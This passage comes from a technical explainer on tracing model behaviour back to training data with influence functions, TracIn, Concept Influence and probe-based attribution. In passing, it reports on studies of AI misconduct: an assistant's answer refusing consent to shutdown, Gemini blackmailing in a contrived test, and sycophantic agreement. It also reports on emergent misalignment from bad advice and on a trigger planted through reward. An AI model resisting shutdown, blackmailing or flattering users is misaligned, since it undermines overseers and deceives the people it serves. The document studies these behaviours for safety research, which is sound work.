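$$\nabla J(\theta^*(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z,\theta^*(\epsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon = 0$, shows how fast the best weights move as the example starts to count for more:

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\theta^*) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

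$H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of $J$. If $f(\theta)$ is a number that measures the behaviour, the chain rule gives the example's influence on it:

$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

Removing the example should change $f$ by about $-I_f(z)/N$.

For each of the model's weights, the behaviour's gradient, $\nabla f$, gives the rate at which the behaviour changes as that weight increases. The example's gradient, $\nabla L$, does the same for the loss on the example. Training reduces the loss by moving the weights in the direction opposite to $\nabla L$, which is why the formula has a minus sign.

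The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the data. The Hessian measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the weights move away from their best values. Koh and Liang describe this curvature as the other examples' "resistance". If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, the same push moves the weights by 0.01 in the first and by 1 in the second.

Koh and Liang showed the effect of including the inverse Hessian with a simple model that told handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left it out, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a particular 7. The full formula showed that many of those images made that 7 harder to recognise.

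### A model with one parameter

Suppose four training examples are labelled 0, 0, 0 and 1 for their stance on some topic, where 1 means support. The model is a single number $\theta$, and the loss on an example with label $y$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$. The average loss is lowest when $\theta$ is the mean of the labels, 0.25.

The behaviour of interest is $\theta$ itself, so its gradient is 1. The fourth example's gradient is $\theta - y = 0.25 - 1 = -0.75$. The second derivative of the loss is 1 everywhere, so the Hessian is 1 too. This gives

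$$I_f(z_4) = -1 \times 1 \times (-0.75) = 0.75, \qquad \text{predicted change on removal} = -\frac{0.75}{4} = -0.1875$$

The formula predicts that removing the fourth example lowers $\theta$ by 0.1875, to 0.0625. But the remaining labels are all 0, so the new mean is actually 0, a drop of 0.25.

The prediction falls short because it follows a straight line where the real relationship is a curve. In this case, the exact solution is

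$$\theta^*(\epsilon) = \frac{0.25 + \epsilon}{1 + \epsilon}$$

The slope of this curve is 0.75 at $\epsilon = 0$, and the influence function uses that slope from there to $\epsilon = -0.25$. But the actual slope rises to 1.33 by $\epsilon = -0.25$, because removing the fourth example also removes its share of the resistance to changes in $\theta$.

When the model is a simple mean, the estimated effect of removing one example is always $(N-1)/N$ of the true effect. The estimate is three-quarters of the true effect with four examples, but only 0.025% too small with 4,000. The error is large again if a developer removes a large group. Suppose 1,000 of the 4,000 labels are 1 and the rest are 0. The estimates for those 1,000 examples add up to a drop of 0.1875, but removing them all lowers the mean by 0.25, as in the four-example case.

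### Approximating the Hessian

A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries, which is far too large to store, let alone invert. Researchers reduce the work by multiplying the inverse Hessian by the behaviour's gradient once, then comparing the result with the gradient of each training example. Older algorithms approximate the product in small steps, but they may need thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

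*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) made the method practical for models with up to 52 billion weights. It used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which ignores interactions between layers. Within each layer, EK-FAC approximates the curvature from two much smaller tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs.

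For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full table would have 256 trillion entries, while the two small ones have 32 million in total. The small tables also define 16 million directions in which the layer's weights can move, and the eigenvalue correction measures the curvature along each one separately.

A developer needs to fit EK-FAC only once per model. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that, in a test on a small language model, the fitting took about 1.2 hours and the comparison that followed took 3.6 seconds. Another method, Arnoldi iteration, needed about 120 times as much computation for the comparison and gave poor estimates.

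Most of the computation then goes into the training examples' gradients. Grosse and colleagues studied pretraining, where calculating a gradient for every text would take as much computation as training the model, so they searched only part of the data. Fine-tuning datasets are small enough that a developer can often estimate every example's influence.

### Leaving out the Hessian

Another approach follows the training process itself. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced a method called TracIn, which starts from a single training step. A step on example $z$ with learning rate $\eta_t$ changes the weights by $-\eta_t \nabla L(z,\theta_t)$. The loss on some other text $z'$, such as an answer that the developer wants to explain, therefore changes by about

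$$L(z',\theta_{t+1}) - L(z',\theta_t) \approx -\eta_t\, \nabla L(z',\theta_t)\cdot \nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

If the dot product is positive, training on $z$ made $z'$ more likely. TracIn adds up these contributions over saved checkpoints $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k\, \nabla L(z,\theta_k)\cdot\nabla L(z',\theta_k)$$

This needs no Hessian. It estimates what an example contributed during training, whereas an influence function estimates what would happen without the example.

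*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that using only some checkpoints can make the estimate less accurate. The choice of checkpoints also matters. When Garima and colleagues used TracIn to look for mislabelled photographs, they found more of the deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more of the trucks with a later one, probably because the model learned these classes at different times. In another test, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full calculation better than the final checkpoint, by which point the gradients had become small.

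In their study of bad advice, Paulo and colleagues used only the final checkpoint, which saves computation but may lose some information from earlier checkpoints. They also replaced the dot product with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two gradients and ignores their lengths, because a few examples with unusually large gradients can otherwise dominate the ranking whatever the behaviour.

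Gradients also take up a lot of storage. Random projection, one of two common ways to shrink them, multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers. On average, the dot product of two shortened lists equals that of the original gradients, and the error gets smaller as the lists get longer. Paulo and colleagues used projections with 256 dimensions.

The other way is to fine-tune with LoRA and compute gradients only for the small matrices it adds. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025), these matrices made up about 1.2 million weights, or 0.12% of the weights of Llama 3.2 1B. With so few weights, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias could use conjugate gradient instead of EK-FAC. Conjugate gradient is a standard method that starts with a guess at the inverse Hessian's effect and improves it step by step.

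Fein and Aranguiz-Dias studied a reward model trained on pairs of summaries, each labelled with the preferred summary. The influence formula works unchanged on such data because the loss on a pair has a gradient like any other loss. They ranked the pairs by influence, with and without the Hessian in the formula. The two rankings largely agreed on which pairs most harmed the reward model's accuracy, but they agreed on the most helpful pairs only about as often as expected by chance. Leaving out the Hessian can therefore change which examples a developer finds.

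Developers with more computing power can use MAGIC, which differentiates through every step of the training run. Quirke and colleagues found that its estimates were far closer than EK-FAC's to the results of actually retraining the model. But MAGIC needs the intermediate states of the training run, so someone who downloads a finished model can use it only for their own fine-tuning.

### Turning a judge's scores into a gradient

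All these methods need a measure of the behaviour that changes smoothly with the model's weights. The simplest choice is the log-probability of one answer. Grosse and colleagues used this to study an answer in which an assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For their model with 52 billion weights, the most influential text they found was a science-fiction scene about Hal, a lonely spaceship computer that does not want its crew to leave. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential texts merely shared words with the answer. One was a news report about a coalition government with "no right to continue existing".

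An influence estimate based on one answer can reflect the answer's wording instead of the value it expresses. A developer who wants to know why a model is misaligned is asking about a pattern across many answers. A model judge can score those answers for misalignment, but its scores are not differentiable with respect to the weights of the model that wrote them.

The solution is to measure the average score the model would receive. If $s(a)$ is the judge's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, then

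$$f(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid q)\, s(a), \qquad \nabla f(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[s(a)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid q)\big]$$

Each answer's score is fixed, but the probability that the model writes it changes smoothly with the weights. The second equation, also used in reinforcement learning, makes it possible to estimate the gradient from a sample of answers.

Paulo and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions and had a judge rate how well each answer aligned with human values, from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the question's average rating from each answer's rating and used the result to weight that answer's gradient. For example, if three answers are rated 8, 8 and 2, the average is 6, so their gradients get weights of +2, +2 and −4. The weights add up to zero, so anything the answers have in common, such as being in English, tends to cancel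 out. The combined gradient points towards alignment, and reversing it gives the direction of misalignment.

The same method would work for a stance. A developer could use the judge's probability of support for a car ban as the score and look for the examples that increased it. The estimate would also reproduce the judge's mistakes, such as GPT-4o's possible confusion about racism in Bhatia and colleagues' study. Rare behaviour is also hard to trace, because if all ten answers to a question get the same rating, every weight is zero and that question contributes nothing to the estimate.

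### Replacing an answer with an activation direction

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, avoid tying the estimate to the words of an answer by using an activation direction instead. Let $a_\ell(x;\theta)$ be the model's internal state at layer $\ell$ when it processes text $x$, and let $v$ be the direction for a concept such as "evil". The behaviour is then how far the state lies along that direction, $v \cdot a_\ell(x;\theta)$, and its influence function is

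$$I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta \big(v\cdot a_\ell(x;\theta)\big)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

The minus sign, which Kowal and colleagues omit, makes a positive score mean that training on $z$ strengthens the concept. The text $x$ is still an answer from the fine-tuned model, but only the part that expresses the concept should now affect the score.

In one example, an answer encouraged violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. The ordinary influence function linked it to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence linked it to data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. The topics found by Concept Influence seem more relevant, but that doesn't prove that those training examples caused the behaviour.

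Concept Influence is as slow as an ordinary influence function, but a series of simplifications makes it much faster. The first is to replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which means ignoring the resistance of the other data. The chain rule then splits each gradient into a part for the layer's state and a part, $J$, for how the weights affect that state:

$$I_v(z) \approx -\,v^\top J_x J_z^\top\, \nabla_{a} L(z)$$

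The second simplification also replaces the product $J_x J_z^\top$ with the identity matrix. This assumes that a change to the model's state for the training example $z$ changes its state for text $x$ in the same way. The estimate then reduces to $-v \cdot \nabla_a L(z)$.

The negative gradient $-\nabla_a L(z)$ is the direction in which the state would have to move to make the training response more likely. Kowal and colleagues approximate it by the difference between the state for the training response $y$ and the state for the response $y'$ that the model would have written itself. The result is a method called projection difference, which other researchers had already proposed on different grounds:

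$$I_{\text{pd}}(z) = v \cdot \big[a_\ell(x_z, y) - a_\ell(x_z, y')\big]$$

This step is based on a plausible resemblance, not a proof. Dropping the model's own response leaves the dot product $v \cdot a_\ell(x_z, y)$.

The dot product doesn't account for what the model already does. Suppose one training response scores 6 along the "evil" direction, and the model's own response would also have scored 6. Another training response scores 4, but the model's own response would have scored 1. The dot product ranks the first example higher, although training on it would probably change little. Projection difference subtracts the model's own score, so the two examples score 0 and 3. The forecast for OLMo and HH-RLHF's "harmless" data failed because of a similar omission.

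Kowal and colleagues timed all four methods on 1,000 examples:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Dot product | 57 |

The first two times do not include fitting the inverse Hessian. If running time grows in proportion to the data, a dataset the size of Alpaca would take almost 17 hours with influence functions and about 50 minutes with the dot product. The two fast methods also need only the model from before fine-tuning, so a developer can use them to screen data in advance.

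However, the fast methods change the scores as well as reducing the computation. Scores from the three methods that use an activation direction generally correlated more strongly with one another than the two fast methods' scores did with those of ordinary influence functions. Kowal and colleagues conclude that the approaches measure different kinds of influence.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still uses gradients, but computes them with respect to the model's internal state instead of its weights. This also makes it possible to trace behaviour to single phrases within an example.

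### Matching preference pairs to a behaviour

A preference pair contains two responses, so a developer can compare the difference between them with a change in the model's behaviour. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* made this comparison for OLMo 2 7B, a predecessor of the OLMo model in the earlier forecasts. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, but only when the request included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

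The researchers collected 150 such requests. For each one, they ran both the old refusal $y^{\text{before}}$ and the new answer $y^{\text{after}}$ through the model as it was before DPO, and averaged the differences in its internal state $h$:

$$b = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150}\big(h(x_i, y_i^{\text{after}}) - h(x_i, y_i^{\text{before}})\big)$$

They then calculated a similar difference for every preference pair in the DPO data and scored the pair by its cosine similarity to $b$:

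$$d_j = h(x_j, y_{w,j}) - h(x_j, y_{l,j}), \qquad \text{score}_j = \frac{b\cdot d_j}{\lVert b\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert}$$

In the highest-scoring pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected response refused. In the lowest-scoring pairs, this was reversed. Sun and colleagues used a similar calculation to make their forecasts for OLMo, but averaged it over the whole dataset instead of scoring each pair.

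Scoring about 378,000 pairs took roughly 12 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor and cost about $30. An adapted version of LESS, a gradient method, took 128 hours and cost about $320, and having GPT-5-mini judge the pairs cost $500. The $30 does not cover building the vector $b$, for which the researchers generated 8,000 candidate requests and sampled hundreds of answers to each.

The method requires knowing which behaviour to look for and having copies of the model from before and after training. Goodfire also tried comparing random prompts with random preference pairs and grouping the results, to find behaviours nobody had thought to check. One group contained both prompts on which the model had become more compliant and pairs that rewarded refusal. Similarity therefore shows that a pair concerns the same kind of behaviour as a prompt, but the sign of the score also matters, and neither proves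 that the pair changed the model.

### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation of the influence function assumes that training has reached the lowest average loss. Developers usually stop before that point, to save money or to keep the model from memorising its data. A large network can also have many equally good solutions, in which case the Hessian has no inverse. The standard remedy, called damping, adds a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. This makes the calculation possible but changes the answer. In the example with four labels, setting $\lambda$ to 1 would halve the predicted drop, from 0.1875 to about 0.094.

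*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divided the gap between influence estimates and real retraining into five parts. Three accounted for most of the gap: retraining starts from random weights and may reach a different solution, damping holds the weights near their current values, and the original training had not finished. The other two, the straight-line approximation and errors in the calculation, were usually at least ten times smaller.

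Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions estimate fairly accurately what would happen if someone adjusted the finished model to count one training example less heavily, while keeping its weights and its other predictions close to what they were. That may be enough to find a mislabelled example, but it is less useful to a developer who plans to delete the example and retrain from scratch.

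Methods that follow the training process, such as TracIn, do not need a finished model, but they assume that each step is small enough for its effect to be approximated by a straight line. They also usually assume plain gradient descent, whereas developers mostly use AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight and carries momentum over from earlier steps. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derived a version for AdamW and tested it on a Llama model fine-tuned on Alpaca. At the lowest learning rate, this version raised the correlation between estimated and real effects from 0.33 to 0.67. At a learning rate 12 times higher, it raised the correlation only from 0.16 to 0.28, since larger steps make the straight-line approximation worse. The errors also build up over the rest of the run, so estimates for examples seen early in training tend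 to be less reliable.

Finally, developers usually predict the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up the individual estimates. This works badly when the examples are near-duplicates. Suppose a dataset contains 500 nearly identical refusals to discuss politics. Deleting one would change almost nothing, because the other 499 teach the same thing. By the end of training, the model may also predict all 500 so well that their gradients are close to zero, so even the sum of their scores will be small. Yet if all 500 had been removed, the model might never have learned to refuse. TracIn can partly avoid this problem if it includes checkpoints from early in training, before the model had learned the pattern.

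## Do influence estimates find the examples that drive a model's values?

Researchers can check influence estimates by deleting the examples that score highest for a behaviour, retraining the model on the rest and measuring the behaviour again. The estimates have passed this test for refusals and for harmful behaviour that came from an identifiable set of bad examples. They have mostly failed it for broader traits, including a liberal lean and a habit of presenting both sides.

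### Every ranking has a top

A method that ranks training examples always puts one of them first, whether or not the data caused the behaviour. Suppose a developer ranks Alpaca's 52,002 examples by their influence on a model's fondness for tea, which comes entirely from pretraining. The top example may still look like a clear outlier, because even if the scores were random draws from a bell curve, the highest would usually be more than four standard deviations above the average. Reading the top examples doesn't help much either, because someone who knows the behaviour can usually find some connection to it.

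*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables of data, warns that a similar gradient is not in itself evidence that an example contributed to a behaviour. It compares three deletions of equal size: the highest-ranked examples, the lowest-ranked ones and a random selection. If $f$ measures the behaviour, $D$ is the dataset and $S$ is the deleted set, the effect of a deletion is

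$$\tau(S) = f(\text{model trained on } D) - f(\text{model trained on } D \text{ without } S)$$

If a ranking is useful, deleting the highest-ranked set should give a larger $\tau$ than deleting the random one. The random deletion serves as a control because removing any data usually shortens training, which can weaken a behaviour regardless of what the deleted examples contained.

### Bad advice with unequal effects

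Paulo and colleagues ran removal tests on emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that models can learn from bad advice on a narrow topic. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice and counted an answer as misaligned if a judge scored it below 3 out of 9. For each deletion, they trained 12 models, varying the random starting point and the order of the data. They compared the influence ranking with a ranking from WildGuard, a model that detects harmful requests and answers.

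| Deleted examples | Misalignment rate after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | almost unchanged |
| 20% with the most influence | about 40% |
| 20% with the least influence | almost 55% |
| 20% that WildGuard rates most harmful | no significant change |
| 20% that WildGuard rates least harmful | about 47% |

The influence ranking passed the test, but misalignment fell by only five percentage points. Every example in this dataset is bad advice, and a small amount is enough to misalign a model. Training on a random 5% of the examples produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of them.

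The differences were larger when the researchers trained models only on selected examples. Training on one 5% subset of the data led to a misalignment rate of up to 60%, and training on another led to only 20%. They also sorted the data into ten equal groups by influence and trained on each group separately. The most influential tenth gave a misalignment rate about 20 points above that of a random tenth, and the least influential tenth about 20 points below. The groups in between mostly followed the same order, so the influence scores were informative across the whole dataset.

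Some of this may reflect how well the examples teach the narrow task. Models trained on the least influential 20% gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset. The highly ranked examples could therefore be more effective lessons in general, rather than especially likely to spread harm to other subjects.

The most influential examples are often absurd. In one, a paralegal who wants to move into software is told that the programming language Go is only for games and that a typewriting certificate would be more useful. In one of the least influential, an engineer with 14 years of experience asks for advanced project management courses and gets a beginner's course. But when Paulo and colleagues had a model rate examples for wrongness, overconfidence, potential harm and other properties, only wrongness and overconfidence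 correlated with influence, and only moderately. Choosing data by these ratings also changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence. The researchers say they have no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential. The tendency for absurd examples to be the most influential also fits poorly with the OpenAI experiments on bad advice, in which subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than obviously wrong ones.

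In another test, half of the advice was good. WildGuard separated the good examples from the bad almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet deleting the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced misalignment more than deleting those that WildGuard ranked highest. The difference was small, but it suggests that influence scores contain some information about an example's effect beyond how harmful it is.

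### Using one model's scores on another

Influence rankings differ between models, so a developer who computes a ranking on a small model may not be able to reuse it for others. Paulo and colleagues compared rankings across models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families. For every model, deleting the most influential fifth of the examples left less misalignment than deleting the least influential fifth, but which examples fell in each group varied by model. On car advice, most pairs of models had rank correlations between 0.3 and 0.6. On career and educational advice, some correlations were negative. Two training runs of the same model typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85.

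When the researchers filtered OLMo's data with scores from other models, the two deletions still usually differed in the expected direction, but by less than with OLMo's own scores. Models from the same family did not clearly agree more than unrelated ones. A list of harmful examples from one model is therefore a rough guide for another, and developers who want the full benefit have to repeat the calculation for their own model.

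### Finding the bad half of a dataset

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B separately on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained one kind of bad example: extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong maths. A judge rated how evil each model's answers were, from 0 to 100. Deleting the highest-ranked examples lowered the score substantially in every case. Training on only the top 10–20% could make a model much worse than training on everything; with insecure code, the score rose from about 1 to about 10.

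Concept Influence, which traces a direction in the model's internal state instead of the wording of an answer, beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Projection difference and the dot product, which need less compute, also did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as the opinions and medical advice did. They were unreliable for wrong maths, where the dot product sometimes failed completely. An arithmetic mistake doesn't look evil, so a method that only measures how evil the text looks has little to detect.

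The researchers then tested OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2–3% is toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the dot product ranked safest gave the same benchmark score and an evil score of 0.8. The 1.5-point reduction in the evil score is small on a 100-point scale. Evil scores also rose with the amount of training data, so the fair comparison is with a random 5%, not the full dataset.

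Influence methods also work well on planted facts. The benchmark *DATE-LM* (2025) includes training examples in which one name replaces another, such as Canada for Italy. Models retrained without the ten highest-ranked examples for each name repeated the false facts less often, and the reduction was larger when influence methods ranked the examples than when simpler baselines did.

### A compliance habit in OLMo 2

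All those researchers knew where the bad data was because someone had planted it. Goodfire's Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri tested their method on a behavior that nobody had planted, OLMo 2's compliance with harmful requests that include a formatting instruction. They used their ranking to edit the set of 378,000 preference pairs, then repeated the DPO stage. They measured the result on 100 answers to each of 120 requests from real users.

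| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Delete the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Delete all pairs with a response from any of four source models | 84% |

The first result is the best evidence that the ranking found a cause, because it came from removing only 8% of the pairs. Rankings from a model judge and a gradient method produced smaller reductions with deletions of this size, although both did better with the smallest deletion. Scores for maths and instruction-following barely changed, but the model refused harmless requests slightly more often.

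Swapping labels is a useful repair but weaker evidence of what caused the habit, because a swapped pair would teach the model to refuse even if the original pair had not contributed to the habit. Swapping also lowered the maths score slightly.

The third result is hard to compare with the others because it came from removing much more data. The responses came from 20 models, and dropping four would delete about 37% of the pairs if all 20 had contributed equally. Each ranking method also selected a different set of four models, and the 84% figure is for the most successful set.

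Goodfire describes many of the top pairs as mislabelled because they reward compliance over refusal. But GPT-4o produced the labels by grading the responses, so they may accurately reflect what it was asked to reward. People would also disagree about how to answer some of the requests, such as one for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. A developer who swaps the label on that pair is deciding that a refusal is the better answer.

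### Seven traits that mostly stayed

In 2026, Rosser and Lee tried the same approach on ordinary features of an assistant. They started with OLMo 3 7B after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples from its developers' SFT data. They chose seven traits that became stronger:

- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides
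- referring to ethical theories
- leaning liberal on politics
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

The researchers ranked the examples for each trait with four kinds of method: EK-FAC, a comparison of changes in the model's activations, a probe (a simple classifier that learns to recognise a trait from the model's internal state), and a model judge that read every example. They then deleted the top 10% or 25% of examples, retrained the model and asked it 100 questions per trait.

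Deleting the examples that the probe or the judge ranked highest reduced refusal. For most of the other traits, no method did better than deleting the same number of examples at random. In a longer test of both-sides framing, deleting more and more examples according to the judge's ranking reduced the trait, but random deletions reduced it just as fast.

The result for "your feelings are valid" is especially surprising. Only about 0.2% of the training examples, roughly 50, contain that phrase or something similar. When the researchers deleted 2,500 examples at a time, the model still used the phrase as often as before.

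Deleting the probe's top examples seemed to reduce references to ethical theories, but the training had failed. The retrained model also scored like the original mid-trained model on every other trait, so it had hardly become an assistant. If the removal test had measured only the target trait, the deletion would have looked successful.

The researchers also tried to edit out a trait by removing bold markers from the training data, but the share of answers with bold type did not fall. This result is less secure than the others because a reader who attempted a quick replication reported that removing the markers did reduce bold type when it covered the right part of the data.

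### Did the rankings fail, or was there nothing to find?

A failed removal test can mean that the method picked the wrong examples or that no small set of examples was responsible. Rosser and Lee therefore ran a control test in which they knew which examples were responsible. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to delete.

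| Method | Bad examples among those deleted | Misalignment after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Model judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |

Deleting the examples selected by the judge eliminated the misalignment, and deleting those selected by the probe nearly did. Deleting those selected by EK-FAC was barely better than deleting examples at random. Each rate comes from 800 answers, so the 1.8-point gap is about what chance alone could produce.

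This shows that ranking, deleting and retraining can work, but the test is easy for a judge because anyone who read the data could tell reckless financial advice from ordinary conversation. The result is weaker evidence that the judge could find the causes of a liberal lean, which might be spread through examples that do not mention politics.

The judge's instructions may have made that harder. For every trait, the judge had to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference, hedging and uncritical compliance. This makes sense for finding the examples that lead to both-sides framing, but less sense for finding those that lead to bold type. But the other three methods did not use these instructions, and they did no better on most traits.

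EK-FAC's poor result conflicts with the tests on career advice, in which it worked slightly better than gradient similarity. The results may differ because the two teams defined the behaviour differently. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) found that this choice strongly affects the quality of influence estimates, and that a definition closely matched to the behaviour can find relevant examples that the usual loss on an answer misses. Paulo and colleagues used a definition of this kind, based on a judge's ratings of many answers. The two teams also used different models, data and software, so it is not yet known how much of the difference is due to the definition.

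### Coding problems produce most of the traits

The strongest evidence that influence estimates had little to find comes from a different experiment, in which Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the mid-trained model only on coding problems and, separately, only on reasoning and science problems. Most of the seven traits appeared anyway, including the liberal lean and both-sides framing. Bold type and reassurance about feelings were weaker than with the full data, and refusal did not increase.

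Few coding problems probably contain arguments for liberal policies. If a model acquires a liberal lean from such problems, deleting the most political tenth of a mixed dataset is unlikely to prevent it.

The results for refusal were what one would expect if the model learns it from particular examples. When the researchers added to the coding data the examples that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal, the model began to refuse, and it refused more than the model trained on the full data without the top 10%. Those examples are therefore enough to produce the trait, and the removal test shows that deleting them weakens it.

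Rosser and Lee suggest that the mid-trained model could already act as an assistant with most of these traits, and that fine-tuning mainly makes it do so consistently. OLMo 3's mid-training data included instructions, worked reasoning and an earlier SFT dataset. In one test, they cut off a fine-tuned model's answer just before a trait appeared and had the mid-trained model continue it. For most traits, the continuation was much the same. Refusal and reassurance about feelings were the exceptions, so fine-tuning seems to have taught those two.

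This explanation also raises doubts about how much the traits had changed. The mid-trained model gave a usable answer only 14.5% of the time, so it often couldn't show a trait. When the researchers started its reasoning with the word "Okay" or counted only its usable answers, its scores moved towards those of the fine-tuned model, and for some traits the difference disappeared. If the change was mostly an improvement in staying on the subject, a removal test can't undo it.

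Reassurance about feelings does not fit the explanation neatly, because filtering did not remove it even though it was one of the two traits that fine-tuning seemed to teach. In the same test on a model that had not been through mid-training, deleting the top 10% was somewhat more effective. Perhaps mid-training had made this habit easy to bring out, or many examples taught it without using the phrase.

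### How far the failure generalises

Rosser and Lee kept their experiment small because retraining took a lot of compute. They used 1% of the SFT data and trained a LoRA adapter instead of all the weights. The resulting model was only a partial assistant and gave usable answers 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the version OLMo's developers released. Full training might teach some traits more firmly, which could make it easier to find the examples that taught them. It would also include 100 times as many examples, so any single one would probably matter less.

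Two other studies suggest that the problem extends beyond small experiments. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) reports that filtering SFT data often works "surprisingly poorly". It examines three traits that Gemini has after SFT and other models do not: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test. This difference makes the traits harder to explain as parts of a general assistant character, though they could still come from Gemini's pretraining.

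*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) studied OLMo 3's tendency to agree with users, which grows during DPO. The paper used a probe to rank the preference pairs, as Goodfire had done, and deleted up to 60,000 of them. This had little effect on agreement, although the same method reduced other behaviours. The paper also replaced DPO with six related algorithms, and the model agreed with users at least as much each time. The tendency is therefore not specific to DPO, and the deletions suggest that it does not depend on a small group of pairs.

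### Tests that begin with the cause

Another way to judge influence estimates is to establish the cause first and then check whether a method finds it. Sindlinger and colleagues did this with small models similar to GPT-2, trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They chose four patterns of English grammar and a set of facts, and trained one model on all the text and another without the sentences that contained the pattern or fact. They kept only the test cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong, then counted how many of the ten sentences ranked most influential came from the removed set.

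The share of top-ranked sentences that contained the right pattern varied widely. With the best method for each pattern, it reached up to 86% for phrases like "There are few cars", 51% for two other patterns, and 30% for words such as "himself". For facts, the figure was at most 35%. A simple keyword search did better than every influence method on "himself", finding the right kind of sentence every time. Gradient similarity, the method that leaves out the Hessian, was consistently the weakest.

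Many of the other top sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "The boy hurt himself", because both link a male noun to a male pronoun. In one test of facts, about two-thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names involved, such as Paris without France. Sindlinger and colleagues conclude that influence functions generally find useful evidence, but that this evidence often lacks the property a researcher is looking for. They also cite Dai and colleagues, who found that deleting influential sentences without the grammar pattern lowered accuracy more than deleting random sentences.

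The results on facts also show that a model may depend little on direct evidence. Removing the sentences that mentioned both names, along with many that mentioned one, lowered accuracy on well-supported facts by less than four percentage points. If a model can still identify a capital city after this, it is less surprising that another model kept saying "your feelings are valid". The comparison with a fine-tuned assistant is only suggestive, because the models tested on facts were very small and trained from scratch, with one run for each amount of data.

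In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) deliberately created a cause for a behavior by giving a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model extra reward during reinforcement learning when it answered the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". In an earlier, closely matched experiment, deleting the rewarded answers lowered the rate of this response by 15 to 35 percentage points, while deleting the same number of other answers had no effect. The rewarded answers were therefore a real cause of the behavior, and the effect was concentrated in them.

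The influence methods picked out rewarded answers at more than four times the rate expected by chance, but a ranking by gradient size alone, which used no information about the behaviour, did about as well. It matched or beat the best influence method in two of three training runs. The influence methods had mostly found the steps at which the model was learning a lot, rather than the answers that taught it to say "QZXBT". When Nautiyal compared individual answers and controlled for fluency, the results changed from run to run. Beating random deletion is therefore weak evidence that a method works, and a ranking should also beat one that ignores the behaviour.

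### Concentrated and diffuse causes

A simple calculation shows why even a perfect ranking can fail a removal test. Suppose each example $i$ contributes an amount $c_i$ to a trait, and the contributions add up. Deleting the set $S$ then removes this share of the trait:

$$\text{share removed} = \frac{\sum_{i\in S} c_i}{\sum_{i} c_i}$$

Take 25,000 examples and delete 2,500 of them. The numbers below are invented.

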